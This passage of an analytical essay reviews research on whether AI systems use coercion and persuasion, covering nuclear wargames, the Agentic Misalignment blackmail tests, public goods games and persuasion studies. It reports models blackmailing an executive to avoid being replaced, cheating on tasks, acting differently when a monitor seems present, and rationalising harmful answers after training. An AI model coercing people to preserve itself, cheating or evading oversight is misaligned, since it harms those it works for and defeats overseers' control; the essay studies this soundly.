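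The second figure, for nuclear use, may include games that involved only threats. It seems to count every choice at or above a limited nuclear strike on Payne's scale, and two of the higher options are threats against cities, which a player could make without firing anything.

All-out nuclear war was rare, happening only three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a slightly less severe option, and the game's random accidents escalated it to all-out war.

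### Blackmail in a simulated company

In Payne's games, models played leaders in a conflict. In a 2025 test, models turned to coercion without being cast in a conflict or asked to threaten anyone. For *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models access to a fictional company's email. In the main scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The models most prone to blackmail threatened to reveal the affair in 79 to 96 percent of trials.

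This fits instrumental convergence, but the scenario gave the model a secret, a deadline and few other ways to save itself. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?* (Hryszko, 2026) describes a follow-up by Gomez that gave models an outside channel for raising their concerns. Across ten models, the blackmail rate fell from 38.7 percent to 1.2 percent. This is one of the few experiments in which models could choose between coercion and a real alternative. But Gomez also found that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 sometimes used sensitive information as a threat when nothing was endangering them or their goals.

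Hryszko ran 3,000 trials of a similar test on four models. Some never coerced anyone. Gemini 2.5 Pro used coercion in 41.5 percent of trials, but this fell to 19 percent when Hryszko changed how the instructions described the model's relationship with the people it worked with, while keeping its goals and the rules the same. If the model had worked out that blackmail was its most efficient option, the new wording shouldn't have made so much difference. It seems more likely that the model was responding to the tone of the situation, or playing the kind of character the situation suggested.

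These tests don't show whether blackmail works, because the executive was fictional and the researchers counted only attempts. A real executive might confess to his wife and have the system switched off. He would also face Schelling's problem of assurance, because even if he gave in, the blackmailer would still know the secret and could use it again.

The 2025 results are also old. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, first drew public attention to AI blackmail. In Smith and colleagues' experiment, its successor Claude Opus 4.6 almost never made threats, even when instructed to coerce. The tests differ too much to measure the change, and a newer model might behave well because it treats the scenario as a test. Lynch and colleagues found that models blackmailed more often when their written reasoning treated the scenario as real.

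Later training can also make a model more willing to do harm. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained some versions of a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow written rules, including rules against doing harm and cheating on tests. They then rewarded the models for breaking a rule. In one experiment, they rewarded answers to harmful requests rewritten as maths problems, and in another, work on coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating.

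The researchers then ran an evaluation from Lynch and colleagues' study. Every version took harmful actions more often after the first kind of training, and slightly more often after the second. Learning the rules beforehand didn't prevent this. The models that had learned the rules still seemed to know them, but they reasoned that the rules didn't apply before giving 92 percent of their harmful answers to the maths problems, for instance because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon".

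Khursheed and colleagues tested only one small model and deliberately used an artificial reward for harmful answers. But their result suggests that an AI could become more coercive without ever finding that coercion works, since nobody had rewarded the models for blackmail. If an AI learned to threaten people as a side effect of other training, its threats would be no better evidence that coercion is efficient than threats from police officers on a crusade.

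### Paying for cooperation

In some experiments, models can choose between punishing and rewarding each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a public goods game, which economists use to study free riding. Each copy received 20 tokens a round for 15 rounds and decided how many to put into a common fund. The experimenters multiplied the fund by 1.6 and shared it equally among the copies.

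With all seven players in one group, each token a player puts in returns 1.6 tokens to the group but only about 0.23 to that player. A player who keeps all 20 tokens therefore gains about 15.4 at the others' expense.

Every round, the players also chose between two groups. In one, they could spend tokens to punish or reward each other after seeing who had contributed. Each token spent on punishment took three from its target, and each token spent on a reward gave its target one. The other players could cancel out the gain from free riding with six tokens of punishment, which took away 18, but they would need 16 tokens of rewards to make contributing as profitable as free riding. A player who wanted the most influence per token had good reason to punish.

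People who played a similar game used 166 punishments for every 100 rewards, but all the models used more rewards than punishments. Seven copies of Llama 3.3 70B almost always joined the group that allowed punishment, but used only about six punishments for every 100 rewards. They contributed an average of 18.7 tokens, slightly more than the people did.

The rewards may not have produced this cooperation, because a model trained to be helpful might have contributed anyway. Several models trained to reason step by step before answering contributed much less, which adds to this doubt. Copies of o1-mini contributed a quarter of their tokens or less 69 percent of the time. The heaviest punisher, o3-mini on its highest setting, earned less than it would have in a group where nobody contributed anything. But that result comes from a single run, the other models had five runs at most, and all the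 models are now old.

Punishment also failed in a newer version of the game, described in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026). AI agents could pay to punish each other, but this didn't increase cooperation in models of any size. Among people, punishment usually raises contributions. The agents tended to punish the wrong player, and some punished the most conspicuous contributor in the first round. In terms of the rule for obedience, q was higher than p, so the punishment gave players a reason to contribute less. Punished agents didn't retaliate, which suggests that they weren't treating punishment as a message about their behaviour.

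In a looser experiment, the start-up Emergence AI put ten agents in each of five simulated towns, with laws against theft, deception and destroying property. Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture. According to Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*, the Claude town had no crime in 15 days, while the Gemini town had 683 crimes. The Grok town had 183 and died out within four days. The GPT-5-mini town had only two, but its agents neglected their own survival and the simulation lasted seven days. With only one town per model, a second run might have turned out quite differently. The crime counts also don't separate threats from theft or lying.

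### When the target is a machine

Meincke and colleagues found that threatening models doesn't generally improve their answers. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) examined whether threats affect how often models cheat. Three of the models in the study cheated, doing so about 68 percent of the time without extra pressure and 67 percent under a threat of shutdown. Repeated failure and criticism raised the rate to 86 percent. The researchers made this comparison after seeing their main results, so it needs repeating.

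In the same study, a hint that a guardian was present (criminologists' term for someone whose presence discourages crime) reduced cheating by GPT-5.6 from 97 to 75 percent of trials, but made no clear difference to the other two models. This faintly resembles the finding that people respond more to the risk of being caught than to the severity of punishment, but the evidence comes from only one model.

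In one respect, these experiments probably make coercion look weaker than it is against people. The AI targets had nothing like a body or a family to lose, so Smith and colleagues could threaten only what a target depended on for its task, or harm to somebody else. A human reviewer might approve the flawed code at once if a stranger threatened her by naming her child's school.

The experiments also leave out most of the ways coercion can hurt the side that uses it. The conversations ended after a few turns, so no target could stay resentful, warn its neighbours, work slowly for a year or join a rival that invaded. Wars and uprisings suggest that such reactions often decide whether coercion benefits the side that uses it, but an eight-turn experiment can't include them. The two errors bias the results in opposite directions, and we don't know which is larger.

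Role-play is also a problem on the other side of the exchange, because a model told that it leads a nuclear power in a crisis may write what such leaders say in novels and strategy textbooks. Its behaviour is then evidence of how it plays the part, which is useful if someone plans to give it that part, but weaker evidence of what it would do in pursuit of its own goal. The main exception is the blackmail test, where the model came up with the threat itself, though the scenario pointed towards it.

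### Persuading people

The best evidence on AI influence over people concerns persuasion, coercion's main alternative, because researchers can ethically let an AI argue with volunteers but not terrorize them. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations.

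The donations matter because they measure behavior rather than stated opinion. Someone who gives money when she could safely refuse has probably changed her mind, at least for the moment. But giving to a charity is much easier than informing on a cousin, and a controller would need people to do things they had strong reasons to refuse.

Persuasion can also be very weak. In November 2026, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla published *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, an experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot secretly argued against its users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, their opinions had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

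If 40 percent of a population supported a policy, a shift of 21 points would raise support to a comfortable majority of 61 percent, while a shift of 1 point would raise it only to 41 percent. Secrecy may not be the only reason for the difference, because the hidden chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, whereas the open one could spend a whole conversation on it. Either way, the result counts against the fear that an AI could quietly steer a population through everyday chats, at least with this method and on this kind of issue.

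It also suggests that a controller using the method that worked would need people who are willing to talk with the AI and listen to its arguments, knowing that it wants to change their minds. Volunteers in an experiment do this readily, but people who hate or distrust the controller may not, and they are the ones it most needs to win over. The controller could force them to listen, but nobody has tested whether an argument still persuades people who are afraid to walk away.
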